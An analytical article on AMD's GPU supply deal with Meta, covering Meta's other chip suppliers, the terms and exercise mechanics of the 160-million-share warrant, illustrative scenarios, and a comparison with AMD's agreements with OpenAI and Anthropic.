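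Its commitments for later years are larger still. A quarterly filing of 22 October 2026 showed about $825 billion of them, mostly for AI computing and infrastructure, according to *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a report by another Chinese financial site, 金融界. The total includes $355.7 billion for leases of data centres and energy facilities that have not yet begun, and $454.5 billion for purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel. At the end of March, those two amounts were $182.9 billion and $237.7 billion. The purchases include cloud computing, electricity and the manufacture of smart glasses. They presumably also include the binding first gigawatt from AMD, but the report does not break the figure down by supplier.

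### Meta's other chips

Meta announced its largest known order from Nvidia on 17 February 2026, a week before the AMD agreement. Nvidia will sell Meta millions of chips over several years, including its Blackwell and newer Rubin GPUs. Nvidia did not disclose the value, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026), but TechSpot cited reports of tens of billions of dollars.

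"Millions" means at least two million. If those were all GPUs drawing about 1,000 watts each, the chips alone would need roughly 2 gigawatts, twice Meta's binding order from AMD. The newest GPUs draw even more. Meta could eventually buy more than that from AMD, but only if it goes far beyond the first gigawatt.

The Nvidia agreement also covers Grace and Vera CPUs, which compete directly with AMD's EPYC. Meta will install them in CPU-only servers as well as alongside GPUs. Meta was therefore increasing competition between the two companies in AMD's main business, CPUs, as well as in Nvidia's, GPUs.

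Meta designs its own chips, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures them. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) cited the Nvidia order as a reason to doubt this programme. But in July, Reuters reviewed an internal memo about Iris, the fourth generation of MTIA. According to The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026), Iris had passed six weeks of testing without major problems and was to enter production in September. Meta intended Iris to supplement the Nvidia and AMD chips it buys in bulk.

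Meta also uses Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for its own AI work and now supplies to other companies. By 22 October 2026, TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

A much larger TPU deal may follow. On 2 December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years from Crux AI, a venture backed by Google's parent Alphabet and investment firm Blackstone. The lease would take about three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans to rent out in 2027, according to *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed Bloomberg's report. Meta was also negotiating with Google Cloud for more computing capacity. Bloomberg's sources expected each deal to be worth tens of billions of dollars, but neither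 was final.

| Chips | Date | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs and CPUs | Announced 17 February 2026 | Millions of chips, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars | Multiyear agreement; number delivered not public |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | Announced 24 February 2026 | 1 gigawatt binding, up to 6 in all | First Helios racks installed and under test in late October |
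| Meta's MTIA "Iris", with Broadcom | Memo reported in July 2026 | Not public | Production planned from September; start not confirmed |
| Google TPUs already in use | Reported 22 October 2026 | Not public | Serving AI models in production |
| Google TPUs from Crux AI | Reported 2 December 2026 | About 375 megawatts for five years | Under negotiation |
| Google Cloud capacity | Reported 2 December 2026 | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation |

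Meta's actions therefore match its stated aim of diversifying. AMD is one of several alternatives to Nvidia and must compete with the others for Meta's later orders. MTIA may be AMD's closest rival within Meta, because at least one MTIA chip is for recommendation and ranking models, as is AMD's custom GPU. If Iris and its successors do that work cheaply, Meta will have less reason to buy the optional 5 gigawatts from AMD.

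### Can AMD's share be estimated?

AMD's share of Meta's computing can only be estimated very roughly. According to the memo that Reuters reviewed, Meta planned to double its AI computing to 14 gigawatts by 2027. If Meta had installed all of AMD's first gigawatt by then, and both figures measured power in the same way, that gigawatt would make up about 7% of the total and about a seventh of the 7 gigawatts that Meta was adding.

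AMD's gigawatt may count only the GPUs, and Meta's 14 gigawatts may count whole data centres. If so, applying Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44 raises AMD's share to about 17%. Meta's hundreds of megawatts of older Instinct GPUs would add a few percentage points. A delay in AMD's deliveries would lower the share.

It is harder to work out how much of Meta's planned capacity the full 6 gigawatts would represent. Meta's "tens of gigawatts" means at least 20, so AMD's share at the end of the decade would be at most 30% if both companies measure gigawatts the same way. If the 6 gigawatts were GPU power alone, the chips would need nearly 15 gigawatts of data centres, or about three-quarters of a 20-gigawatt total. That seems unlikely for a company that is also buying millions of chips from Nvidia. Either Meta plans to build well over 20 gigawatts, or AMD's figure covers more than the GPUs, or Meta does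 not expect to buy all 6 gigawatts.

These are all shares of electricity. AMD's share of Meta's computing could be quite different, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt, and SemiAnalysis reported that Meta's custom GPU has much less computing power than the standard one.

### What a second supplier gives Meta

Buying from AMD gives Meta leverage over Nvidia on price. If Nvidia were its only possible supplier, Meta could refuse a high price only by going without chips. Meta can now credibly threaten to place its next order with AMD, because AMD's GPUs already run in Meta's data centres. Meta also has leverage over AMD, since five of the six gigawatts are optional and Meta could instead use chips from Nvidia, Google or its own designs.

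ABI Research argued that AMD's use of warrants left its customers with more power. The warrant is probably the clearest public sign of Meta's bargaining power, because a supplier with plenty of other buyers has little reason to offer a customer its shares. Meta signed with Nvidia a week before it announced the AMD agreement. It may have used the talks with AMD to get a better price from Nvidia, but neither Nvidia's prices nor the details of those negotiations are public.

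Buying from several suppliers also gives Meta some protection against shortages. ABI Research noted that Nvidia was selling as many chips as it could produce, so Meta might not have been able to get all the chips it wanted from Nvidia at a reasonable price. AMD had reserved manufacturing capacity at TSMC that Meta could not have reached through Nvidia, and ordering from AMD gives Meta access to part of it. A second supplier also helps if a new Nvidia chip arrives late or has a serious fault.

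This protection has a large gap because TSMC makes the chips for all four designers. An earthquake or blockade that stopped its factories in Taiwan would disrupt the supply of Nvidia, AMD, Google and MTIA chips at the same time. High-bandwidth memory is another shared weak point, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Lisa Su warned that tight supply could affect the schedule for Meta's order.

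Influence over AMD's designs may be worth more to Meta than either of these. AMD said in October that its work with Meta would also shape the MI500 series, the generation after the one Meta is now receiving, so Meta can ask for changes while the chip is still in development. Nvidia also consults its large customers, but Meta matters more to AMD than to Nvidia because AMD has far fewer customers of its size.

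The Helios rack shows how much Meta can influence AMD's designs. ABI Research considered the rack's extra-wide design very specific to AMD and Meta, and suitable for only a narrow range of data centres. Meta got the rack it wanted, but AMD may have trouble selling it to companies with ordinary data centres. Meta's influence is limited by AMD's other customers. OpenAI has an order of the same size, and AMD can't design a generation of GPUs around recommendation systems if other customers want to run language models.

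### The cost of several kinds of chip

For every additional kind of chip, Meta's software engineers have to tune each important model, check that it gives the same results as on other chips, and find the cause when it doesn't. If Meta had 20 important models, its engineers would maintain 20 versions for one family of chips, but they might have to maintain 80 for Nvidia, AMD, Google and MTIA chips. They would also have to repeat some of the tuning for each new generation of hardware.

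AMD adds more of this work than Nvidia does. ABI Research judged that AMD's systems still inspired less confidence than Nvidia's, and that ROCm still had to catch up. Meta can share software between AMD's custom and standard GPUs, but this does not help it move programs from Nvidia's chips.

Meta can keep engineering costs down by giving each kind of chip a few jobs instead of making every model run on every chip. In February, it described its suppliers as partners that "support different workloads". But specialised chips are poor substitutes for one another. If Nvidia's deliveries stopped, Meta could not easily move its largest language models to AMD GPUs bought for recommendations. Moving ranking work to AMD would still give some indirect help, because it would free Nvidia GPUs for language models.

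Software that runs on different chips is also making it easier to switch between them. Until 2026, two widely used programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM, ran on TPUs through Google's JAX framework, which was awkward for a company that works in PyTorch. Tom's Hardware reported that new versions work directly with PyTorch and mostly don't require code to be rewritten. This makes it more practical for Meta to use different chips, but it also helps Google compete with AMD for Meta's orders.

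Meta buys so many chips that the cost of making its software work on AMD's GPUs is small by comparison. Suppose it employed 1,000 engineers only for this work, at $500,000 a year each, or $500 million a year in total. AMD expects revenue of at least $10 billion per gigawatt, so if Meta bought 1.3 gigawatts a year, it would pay AMD at least $13 billion. The engineers' pay would be at most about 4% of that, so Meta would recover it if AMD's chips were about 4% cheaper than the alternative for the same work. A company that spent $100 million a year on chips could never recover that much, which is one reason AMD's biggest GPU orders come from a handful of very large buyers.

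## How does the warrant work?

Meta earns its AMD shares by buying GPUs, but it can take them only if AMD's share price also rises far enough. Most of the terms are in AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026), a contract that both companies signed.

The one-cent purchase price is very unusual, because companies usually set the purchase price in a warrant close to the market price or above it. If an ordinary warrant let Meta buy AMD shares at $600 and the market price rose to $610, Meta would gain $10 a share. With a purchase price of one cent, it would gain $609.99. Once Meta has earned all 160 million shares, it can buy them for a total of only $1.6 million.

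One cent is also the par value of AMD's shares, a nominal minimum price that dates from older company law. Under the warrant, the purchase price cannot fall below par value.

### The conditions for each tranche

AMD divided the 160 million shares into tranches, or portions. A tranche vests when Meta has bought enough GPUs and AMD's share price has reached a set level. Meta then has to meet further conditions before it can exercise the warrant and take the shares.

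In its summary of the purchase conditions, AMD tied the first tranche to "shipment" of the first gigawatt but the last to "purchasing" all 6 gigawatts. The difference could matter, because a customer may order chips many months before they arrive. AMD has not disclosed whether a later tranche vests when Meta places an order, when Meta pays or when AMD ships the chips.

The required AMD share price rises with each tranche, reaching $600 for the last one. Meta could therefore buy a gigawatt of GPUs and still have to wait for the share price to reach the threshold. This protects AMD's existing shareholders to some extent, since they face the most dilution only if their shares have become more valuable.

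The thresholds are fixed prices, however, so AMD's stock could reach them because the whole market rose, not only because Meta's orders helped to raise it. In its first-quarter 2026 report, AMD (2026) mentioned an additional stock-performance test for the similar warrant it gave OpenAI, but none for Meta's.

Meta must also meet the remaining conditions, which AMD describes only as "technical and commercial". They might concern how soon Meta puts the chips into service or which software it runs on them, but that is a guess. If Meta doesn't meet them, it could be unable to take its shares even if it buys every gigawatt and every price threshold is met.

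AMD reported that no shares had vested by 28 March 2026, as expected, since it had not yet shipped any of the first gigawatt. The warrants began to affect AMD's accounts later in the year, when the company took a $1.1 billion charge for the OpenAI and Meta deals, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

### What AMD redacted

AMD blacked out all six exhibits at the end of the warrant. Three of them are a purchase form, an assignment form and the wording of a notice about resale, which probably matter little to outsiders. The other three are more important:

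- Exhibit D lists "restricted persons", to whom Meta may not knowingly sell its shares without AMD's consent.
- Exhibit E contains the vesting schedule.
- Exhibit F contains the conditions for exercise.

Without Exhibit E, outsiders do not know how many tranches there are, how many shares each contains or what the thresholds below $600 are. They also do not know how the companies measure the share price. A single trade at $600 might be enough, or the price might have to average $600 over several weeks. The price might have to be above the threshold when Meta completes a purchase, or it might only need to have reached the threshold at some point.

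The published part of the warrant averages AMD's share price over either five or ten trading days, but for other purposes, and the vesting schedule may use neither method. The choice of method matters because AMD's shares climbed above $600 in 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, and a short rise could meet the price condition under one method but not another. Under any method, the final tranche could not vest until Meta had also bought 6 gigawatts of chips.

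AMD says it made the redactions because the information is confidential and "not material", meaning not important enough to affect an investor's decisions. That is debatable, because Meta has committed to buying only one gigawatt, so the size of the first tranche largely determines what AMD gives for the part of the order that is certain. At $600 a share, a first tranche of 10 million shares would be worth $6 billion, while one of 60 million would be worth $36 billion. But investors know the maximum number of shares, the purchase price and the highest threshold, so they can work out the largest possible cost.

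### How Meta takes the shares

To exercise the warrant, Meta returns it to AMD with a completed form and pays the purchase price. Meta can buy all the available shares at once, or buy some and ask AMD for a new warrant covering the rest. AMD always has to keep enough shares in reserve to meet Meta's claim.

Meta can pay in cash or use a cashless exercise, in which it gives up a few of the shares instead. The formula is:

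X = Y(A − B) / A

- X is the number of shares Meta receives.
- Y is the number of shares for which it exercises the warrant.
- A is the market value of one AMD share.
- B is the purchase price, normally $0.01.

A is the average of AMD's volume-weighted average prices for the five trading days before the exercise. Each day's price is the total amount paid for AMD shares that day divided by the number of shares traded.

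Suppose Meta exercises the warrant for all 160 million shares when A is $600. The purchase price would be 160,000,000 × $0.01 = $1.6 million. At $600 each, it takes about 2,667 shares to cover that amount. The formula gives the same result:

X = 160,000,000 × (600 − 0.01) / 600 = 159,997,333.33

AMD would issue 159,997,333 shares and pay Meta $200 in cash for the remaining third of a share. If AMD's share price were only $300, Meta would give up about 5,333 shares, still a tiny fraction of the total. In a cashless exercise of an ordinary warrant, the holder can give up a much larger fraction. If the purchase price were $300 and the market price $600, the holder would give up half the shares.

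AMD normally has five business days to deliver the shares, but it may have to wait longer if competition authorities need to review the transaction. The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report certain large acquisitions, including share purchases, and to observe a waiting period before completing them. The authorities might ask whether a large stake would give Meta influence over a supplier that also serves its competitors.

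If AMD and Meta conclude that they need approval, they generally have to file for it within 20 business days. They must make reasonable efforts to obtain it, but neither company has to sell a business or accept limits on its operations. For example, if the authorities demanded that Meta give up its own chip programme, Meta could refuse, but it might then be unable to take the shares.

### Expiry and cancellation

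Meta has until 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 23 February 2031 to exercise the warrant. What happens to a tranche at the deadline depends on which conditions Meta has met.

| Position of a tranche at expiry | Result |
|---|---|
| It has not vested | The shares lapse |
| It has vested, but Meta has not met the exercise conditions | The shares lapse |
| Meta has met every condition but has not exercised the warrant | Exercise happens automatically |
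| Meta has irrevocably committed to exercise and is waiting only for regulatory approval | The deadline moves back by 180 days, to 22 August 2031 |

Because the exercise is automatic, Meta cannot lose fully earned shares by missing the deadline. The 180-day extension gives regulators time to finish a review, but Meta cannot use it to buy more GPUs, wait for a higher share price or meet an outstanding technical condition.

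The warrant can also end early if AMD terminates the purchase agreement "for cause". AMD has not published its definition of cause, but the term usually means that the other party has seriously broken the contract. Meta would then lose every tranche that it could not yet exercise, but it would still receive any shares for which it had met all the conditions.

Nothing in the published text reverses the vesting of a tranche if AMD's share price later falls. If the last tranche vested at $600 and the price then halved, Meta could still take the shares, though each would be worth $300.

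### Votes and sales

Until Meta exercises the warrant, it cannot vote at AMD's shareholder meetings and receives no dividends. Once it owns the shares, it has the same rights as any other shareholder. The warrant does not give Meta a seat on AMD's board, and the published text does not restrict how Meta may vote its shares.

Meta cannot sell the warrant itself without AMD's consent, though Meta can transfer it to a company it controls. Investors therefore cannot trade the warrant on a market.

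Meta can sell the shares it receives much more freely. It needs AMD's consent only to sell to one of the restricted persons in Exhibit D, who may be AMD's competitors or investors AMD does not want as large shareholders. This limit does not apply to ordinary stock market sales in which Meta does not know the buyer. Meta has to give AMD at least five business days' notice of a private sale of more than 10 million shares or 10% of AMD's recent average daily trading volume, whichever is higher.

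US securities law also restricts how Meta can sell the shares. A company normally has to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission before investors can sell them to the public. AMD issued the warrant privately, without registration, so Meta may have to hold its shares for a time before it can sell them freely. AMD agreed to remove the notice restricting their resale once Meta has held them for at least a year and can sell them without registration, unless Meta is an affiliate of AMD.

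The time a holder has owned a warrant sometimes counts towards the holding period of shares acquired through a cashless exercise. If that rule applied here, it would be a better reason for Meta to choose a cashless exercise than the $1.6 million Meta would save.

Meta can also ask AMD to help it sell sooner. The two companies signed a separate registration rights agreement, which AMD published with the warrant. Meta has three kinds of right under it:

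- **Demand registration:** Meta can ask AMD once to register shares for a public sale through investment banks. AMD has to do this only if the sale is likely to raise at least $100 million.
- **Piggyback registration:** If AMD registers shares for a sale of its own, Meta can ask to include some of its shares. If there are too many for the market to absorb, AMD's shares take priority.
- **Block trades:** AMD has to help Meta sell large blocks of shares overnight through banks, but no more than once in a calendar year and five times in all.

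AMD pays the costs of registration, while Meta pays the banks' commissions and its own lawyers. AMD can delay a demand registration by up to 75 days if it would interfere with a major acquisition or force AMD to reveal confidential information too early. The agreement lasts until 23 February 2036 at the latest, five years after the warrant expires.

These numerical limits apply to AMD's help, not to the number of shares Meta can sell through ordinary trades once securities law allows it. If Meta sold all 160 million shares in five equal blocks, each block of 32 million shares would be worth $19.2 billion at $600 a share. Sales of that size could push down AMD's share price, so Meta would probably prefer to sell more gradually.

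The published terms do not require Meta to keep the shares it earns, so it could sell each tranche and continue to buy GPUs only to earn the next one. This weakens one of AMD's arguments for the warrant. On AMD's February conference call, Lisa Su described the warrant as "a very aligned incentive structure", because Meta benefits when AMD's share price rises. That is true while Meta is still earning shares, but it need not be true afterwards.

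### Stock splits, dividends and takeovers

Companies sometimes split their shares, replacing each one with two or more cheaper shares. If AMD split its shares two for one, the warrant would cover 320 million shares instead of 160 million, so Meta would still be entitled to the same proportion of the company.

The purchase price would normally fall in the same proportion, to half a cent. But it cannot go below par value, so Meta would still pay one cent a share unless AMD also lowered the par value. Its total payment would rise from $1.6 million to $3.2 million, which would make no practical difference.

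The effect on the vesting thresholds could be far larger. After a two-for-one split, a $600 share would become two $300 shares. If the last threshold stayed at $600, AMD's value would have to double again before the tranche could vest. The companies are unlikely to have intended that, and Exhibit E probably provides for splits, but the published adjustments cover only the number of shares and the purchase price.

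If AMD paid a cash dividend, the number of shares in the warrant would increase to make up for the dividend Meta would not receive on shares it had not yet taken. The new number would be the old one multiplied by P / (P − D), where P is AMD's average closing price over the ten trading days before the dividend date and D is the dividend per share. With a price of $500 and a dividend of $5, the warrant would grow to 160 million × 500 / 495, or about 161.6 million shares.

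The adjustments do not compensate Meta when AMD issues new shares to others, including OpenAI. Those shares would reduce Meta's potential percentage of AMD in the same way they reduce other shareholders' percentages.

In a takeover or reorganisation, AMD's shareholders might exchange their shares for shares in another company. Meta could then use the warrant to obtain whatever it would have received as an AMD shareholder. The published text does not provide for unvested tranches to vest early in such a case. It is unclear how the companies would apply a $600 threshold if AMD's shares no longer traded.

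### Three invented cases

The vesting schedule is secret, so the following cases use an invented one. It has six equal tranches of 26.7 million shares, one for each gigawatt. The share-price thresholds rise in steps of $50, from $350 for the first tranche to $600 for the last. AMD's share price has to reach a threshold only once before the warrant expires, and a tranche vests when AMD has shipped the chips for that gigawatt. The cases also assume that Meta meets every exercise condition and obtains any approval it needs.

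| Invented case | Shipped by 23 February 2031 | Highest share price | Shares Meta receives | Shares that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price stays below $600 | 6 gigawatts | $580 | 133.3 million | 26.7 million |
| Meta stops early | 1 gigawatt | Above $600 | 26.7 million | 133.3 million |
| Purchases run late | 4 gigawatts | Above $600 | 106.7 million | 53.3 million |

**The price stays below $600.** If Meta buys all 6 gigawatts but AMD's share price peaks at $580, Meta receives the first five tranches, worth about $77 billion at that price, and loses the last. If the price instead reached $600, about 3% higher, Meta would receive all 160 million shares, worth $96 billion, or 24% more. The real schedule must contain similar jumps, although their size is unknown.

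AMD does well in this case. It sells all 6 gigawatts, which would bring in at least $60 billion by its own estimate of at least $10 billion per gigawatt, and it issues a sixth fewer shares than the maximum. Its shareholders would probably still have preferred a share price above $600.

If AMD's share price had never reached $350 in this example, Meta would have bought 6 gigawatts of chips and received no shares. Meta therefore cannot treat the warrant as a guaranteed discount, and has to be willing to buy the chips at the agreed price even without the shares.

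If AMD's share price passes $600 but Meta buys only the first gigawatt, which it is committed to buy, Meta receives 26.7 million shares, worth $16 billion at $600 each. It misses out on the last five tranches, worth $80 billion, because they also depend on further purchases, even though every price threshold has been met.

AMD avoids issuing 133.3 million shares, but it loses orders for 5 gigawatts, worth at least $50 billion. If the one completed gigawatt brought in only $10 billion, AMD would also have given Meta shares worth more than its entire revenue from those chips. This depends on the invented size of the first tranche, and AMD's revenue per gigawatt may be well above $10 billion. AMD could reduce the risk by making the first tranche small or by setting exercise conditions that require Meta to keep buying.

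At $600 a share, each additional gigawatt would earn Meta another $16 billion in AMD shares, which could cover much or all of the cost of the chips. Meta would therefore probably stop buying only if it had a serious problem. If the chips performed badly, though, AMD's share price might never have passed $600.

**Purchases run late.** In this scenario, AMD's share price passes $600, but AMD ships only four of the 6 gigawatts before the warrant expires and the other two over the following year. Meta receives four tranches, worth $64 billion at $600 a share, and loses the other two, worth $32 billion. AMD earns revenue from all 6 gigawatts but issues only two-thirds of the shares.

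Under the published text, the expiry date stays the same whatever causes the delay. Meta would lose the shares whether its data centres were not ready or AMD could not make the chips in time. If AMD were already running late, its shareholders could gain from a further delay, because the revenue would only be postponed, while the shares would be cancelled permanently. Meta's lawyers presumably saw this problem, and the redacted schedule may protect Meta from delays that AMD causes.

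The result would also change if later tranches vested when Meta placed a binding order. Meta could then order the last 2 gigawatts in early 2031, before it had anywhere to put the chips, and still earn all the shares.

AMD and Meta can change any term of the warrant, including the deadline, if both agree in writing. AMD would have little reason to extend the deadline without getting something in return, but it might do so for a larger order or a commitment to buy its next generation of chips.

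## How closely does the deal copy AMD's agreement with OpenAI?

The main terms are almost identical. On 5 October 2025, AMD signed an agreement with OpenAI for 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs and gave it a warrant for 160 million shares at one cent each. Four and a half months later, Meta agreed to the same number of gigawatts and got a warrant for the same number of shares. The Decoder called the second deal "basically copy-pasted", and the legal documents largely support this. Many clauses in the two warrants match almost word for word, and both end with the same six blacked-out exhibits.

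The table compares the 8-K filings in which AMD disclosed the OpenAI agreement and AMD disclosed Meta's.

| Term | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Date signed | 5 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
| Contract | New purchase agreement for Instinct products | Eighth amendment to a 2023 master purchase agreement |
| Purchases needed for all the shares | 6 gigawatts | 6 "gigawatt equivalent" |
| Binding purchase | First gigawatt | First "gigawatt equivalent" |
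| Chips in the first gigawatt | MI450 series | "Certain" Instinct products |
| Shares in the warrant | 160 million | 160 million |
| Purchase price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| First tranche vests | After delivery of the first gigawatt | Upon shipment of the first gigawatt |
| Highest share-price threshold | $600 | $600 |
| Other test of AMD's stock | "Stock performance thresholds" | None disclosed |
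| Conditions before exercise | Technical and commercial | Technical and commercial |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031, with up to 180 more days for regulatory approval |

Meta and OpenAI each have to buy only one of the six gigawatts. That obligation comes from the purchase agreements, which AMD has not published, rather than the warrants. In OpenAI's warrant, AMD described the shares as "a material inducement" to sign and an incentive to make "substantial purchases". Meta's warrant has no such sentence, but inducing Meta to sign is also a stated purpose in its registration rights agreement.

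### Differences in the main terms

OpenAI's extra stock test could be the most valuable difference for Meta. AMD has not explained the test, but it might compare AMD's shares with those of other chip companies, or require them to rise by a certain amount over a certain period. If it compares them with other companies' shares, a boom in all chip stocks might satisfy Meta's $600 condition but not OpenAI's extra test. Meta's secret vesting schedule may include a similar test, but AMD has not mentioned one in its public summaries.

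Meta also has more time than OpenAI to take its 6 gigawatts. Each warrant lasts five years, but AMD planned to start shipping to both customers in the second half of 2026, when much of OpenAI's first year had already passed. Counting from 1 July 2026, OpenAI would have to take about 1.4 gigawatts a year to reach 6 before its warrant expires, and Meta about 1.3. AMD would have to supply about 2.7 gigawatts a year in total. If it fell behind, its choice of whose racks to ship first could determine which customer lost shares.

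"Delivery" probably comes only days or weeks after "shipment", the time a rack spends in transit. The difference would matter mainly if a warrant expired while the last racks of the first gigawatt were in transit, which is unlikely so early in the order.

AMD describes the chips more specifically for OpenAI than for Meta. OpenAI's first gigawatt must be MI450-series GPUs, while the rest can be any Instinct GPUs. For Meta, AMD refers throughout to "certain" Instinct products and lists them in the secret vesting schedule. Meta may therefore buy some Instinct GPUs, perhaps from older generations, that don't count towards its shares.

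The two orders may also measure gigawatts differently. When AMD announced the OpenAI agreement, RTÉ reported that OpenAI would build a one-gigawatt "facility" with the MI450, and that the full 6 gigawatts meant hundreds of thousands of chips. If 6 gigawatts covers fewer than a million chips, each accounts for more than 6,000 watts on average. A standard MI455X needs about 5,400 watts, including its share of the whole data centre's power, so RTÉ's figure can be right only if OpenAI's gigawatts cover entire facilities and its later chips use more power. "Hundreds of thousands" may have been a loose description. But if it was accurate, and Meta's "gigawatt equivalent" covers less of the building's power, Meta's 6 gigawatts would include more chips than OpenAI's.

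Purchases by authorised third parties count towards both warrants. For Meta, these purchases must be solely for Meta's benefit, but AMD disclosed no such condition for OpenAI. OpenAI runs much of its computing in data centres owned by cloud companies, which might use the same racks for other customers. It is unclear how much of that shared equipment would count, though the unpublished purchase agreement may specify this.

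### Smaller changes in the warrants

OpenAI's warrant has a clause that Meta's lacks. It lets OpenAI transfer the warrant or the shares to institutional investors, including its own shareholders, if its lawyers see a risk under the Investment Company Act of 1940 and the investors do not compete with AMD. The act regulates companies that mainly hold securities, such as mutual funds, but it can also cover an ordinary company if shares in other companies make up too much of its assets. At $600 each, 160 million AMD shares would be worth $96 billion. Meta presumably did not need the clause, because the AMD shares would be a small part of its total assets, which include its data centres.

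This exception could weaken the incentive AMD meant to create. If OpenAI gave the unvested part of its warrant to its shareholders, those shareholders would receive AMD's shares when OpenAI bought more chips, and OpenAI would benefit only indirectly.

Meta has more control over how its warrant works than OpenAI does. When Meta exercises its warrant, it and AMD jointly calculate the share price and control the strategy for getting approval from competition authorities, whereas AMD does both alone for OpenAI. The 180-day extension for regulatory approval is also new, but it may add little in practice because OpenAI's warrant already allows AMD to deliver the shares after a review ends, provided that OpenAI exercised the warrant in time.

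Some other terms favor OpenAI. AMD cannot unreasonably refuse to let OpenAI sell shares to investors on AMD's restricted list, but Meta has no such protection. OpenAI can ask AMD to register shares for up to three public sales through investment banks, no more than one a year, while Meta can ask only once. Meta has the block trades instead, and its registration rights can last until 2036, compared with 2033 for OpenAI.

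Both warrants treat the shares as a discount on chips for tax purposes, but only Meta's tax clause refers to the "purchase or lease" of products. Meta may therefore have wanted the option of leasing some of the hardware, though AMD has not said that any will be leased.

These changes leave the basic exchange of shares for orders intact. The lawyers seem to have started from OpenAI's warrant and adapted it for Meta. Outsiders can't tell whether the tranches are the same size or have the same intermediate price thresholds, because AMD blacked out both vesting schedules.

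### The same terms for two different customers

Meta can probably afford the chips. The minimum of $13 billion a year for 1.3 gigawatts would be about 5% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Capital spending has made its free cash flow negative, but Meta could cut that spending and still have a very profitable advertising business.

OpenAI is a private company that depends on outside investors to finance its growth and on partners such as Microsoft and Oracle for data centres. Before it can use another gigawatt of AMD's chips, someone has to raise the money, build the data centre and secure the electricity. OpenAI may be unable to pay for all 6 gigawatts on time, even if it wants them.

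AMD's main risk in the Meta deal is that Meta will choose other chips over the optional five gigawatts. AMD runs some of this risk with OpenAI too, since OpenAI has alternatives, including a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips with Broadcom. But OpenAI might also have to give up part of its expansion for lack of money, while Meta could afford whichever supplier it chose.

OpenAI could also sell the AMD shares it gets through its warrant to pay for chips or data centres, which Meta has less need to do. This would work best while AI stocks were rising, when OpenAI would also find it easiest to raise money elsewhere. If investors lost confidence in AI, AMD's share price would probably fall just as OpenAI found it harder to raise money, so the warrant would be worth less when OpenAI needed the money more. Meta would probably order fewer chips in such a slump too, but it would still have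 advertising revenue.

AMD's shareholders also have much more information about Meta's finances than about OpenAI's. As a listed company, Meta publishes its cash flow and purchase commitments every quarter, so shareholders can see whether it is running short of money. Meta's listed parent company signed its warrant agreement with AMD, while OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an operating company below OpenAI's ultimate parent, signed the other. AMD has not disclosed whether OpenAI's parent guarantees the purchases.

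Meta may be the riskier customer in one respect. If OpenAI reduced its order, AMD could offer the standard MI450 chips to Anthropic, Microsoft or others, but it might struggle to resell finished GPUs customised for Meta, particularly if they have only a third of the standard memory. The loss would be smaller if Meta gave notice early, because AMD appears to assemble both versions from the same dies and could put unused ones into standard GPUs.

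### Did OpenAI's deal set a precedent?

On AMD's conference call on 24 February, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why AMD needed to give up so much of its equity if the product was good, and whether every MI450 customer would now ask for the same. Lisa Su replied that she did not think every customer was "of this size and scale".

Timothy Arcuri of the investment bank UBS said Meta's agreement sounded like the "exact same deal" OpenAI had received, down to the share prices. He asked whether Meta had seen OpenAI's terms and made them a condition of signing, and whether Amazon or another large buyer would now want them too.

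Su said AMD had not set out to do "something similar with other customers". She pointed to Meta's long history with AMD and its work on new AI models, and said only a handful of companies were building on such a scale. She called the agreements "different deals" but named no difference in the financial terms. She also did not say whether Meta would have bought the chips without the warrant. When Harsh Kumar of Piper Sandler asked whether AMD had competed against other suppliers for the order, Su described a collaboration between the companies but did not say whether AMD had faced competition.

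A later answer from Su makes Arcuri's suspicion more plausible. She said the Meta deal was still "very much in the works" in November 2025, when AMD set its long-term financial targets. By then AMD had published OpenAI's warrant, so Meta's negotiators could read most of it. They would have had good reason to ask for the same number of shares, and AMD would have found it awkward to offer fewer to a richer customer placing an equally large order. There is no direct evidence of what Meta demanded, but the matching numbers are hard to explain as coincidence.

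AMD hoped from the beginning that OpenAI's order would attract other buyers. In October 2025, according to RTÉ, its executives predicted that the agreement would help bring in over $100 billion of additional sales within four years, from OpenAI and others. They presumably expected OpenAI's choice to give other buyers confidence in AMD's chips. The agreement also showed those buyers what AMD was willing to offer for a large order.

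### What other customers received

The best test is the agreement AMD announced in July 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of standard MI455X GPUs in Helios racks, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD announced no warrant, but it committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future". It gave no date or price for the shares, and described no link between the investment and Anthropic's purchases. The companies will also use Claude to improve AMD's ROCm software, and AMD will adopt Claude widely in its engineering teams.

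OpenAI and Meta can become AMD shareholders, whereas AMD will become a shareholder in Anthropic. In February, ABI Research contrasted AMD's warrants with Nvidia's practice of taking stakes in its customers. Five months later AMD adopted the same practice, which is one reason critics call such deals circular.

The Anthropic terms look much cheaper for AMD's shareholders than the warrants. The investment comes to at most $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and AMD gets Anthropic shares in return. The warrants cover an average of 26.7 million AMD shares per gigawatt, for which AMD receives almost nothing beyond the chip orders. Those shares would be worth $12 billion at $450 each, the fair value that Morningstar's *AMD* (2026) estimated in July. A fully vested warrant would therefore cost AMD almost five times as much per gigawatt as the Anthropic investment, even if that investment became worthless.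 But AMD has to find cash for the investment, whereas it would issue new shares for the warrants, and only if its share price reaches the thresholds.

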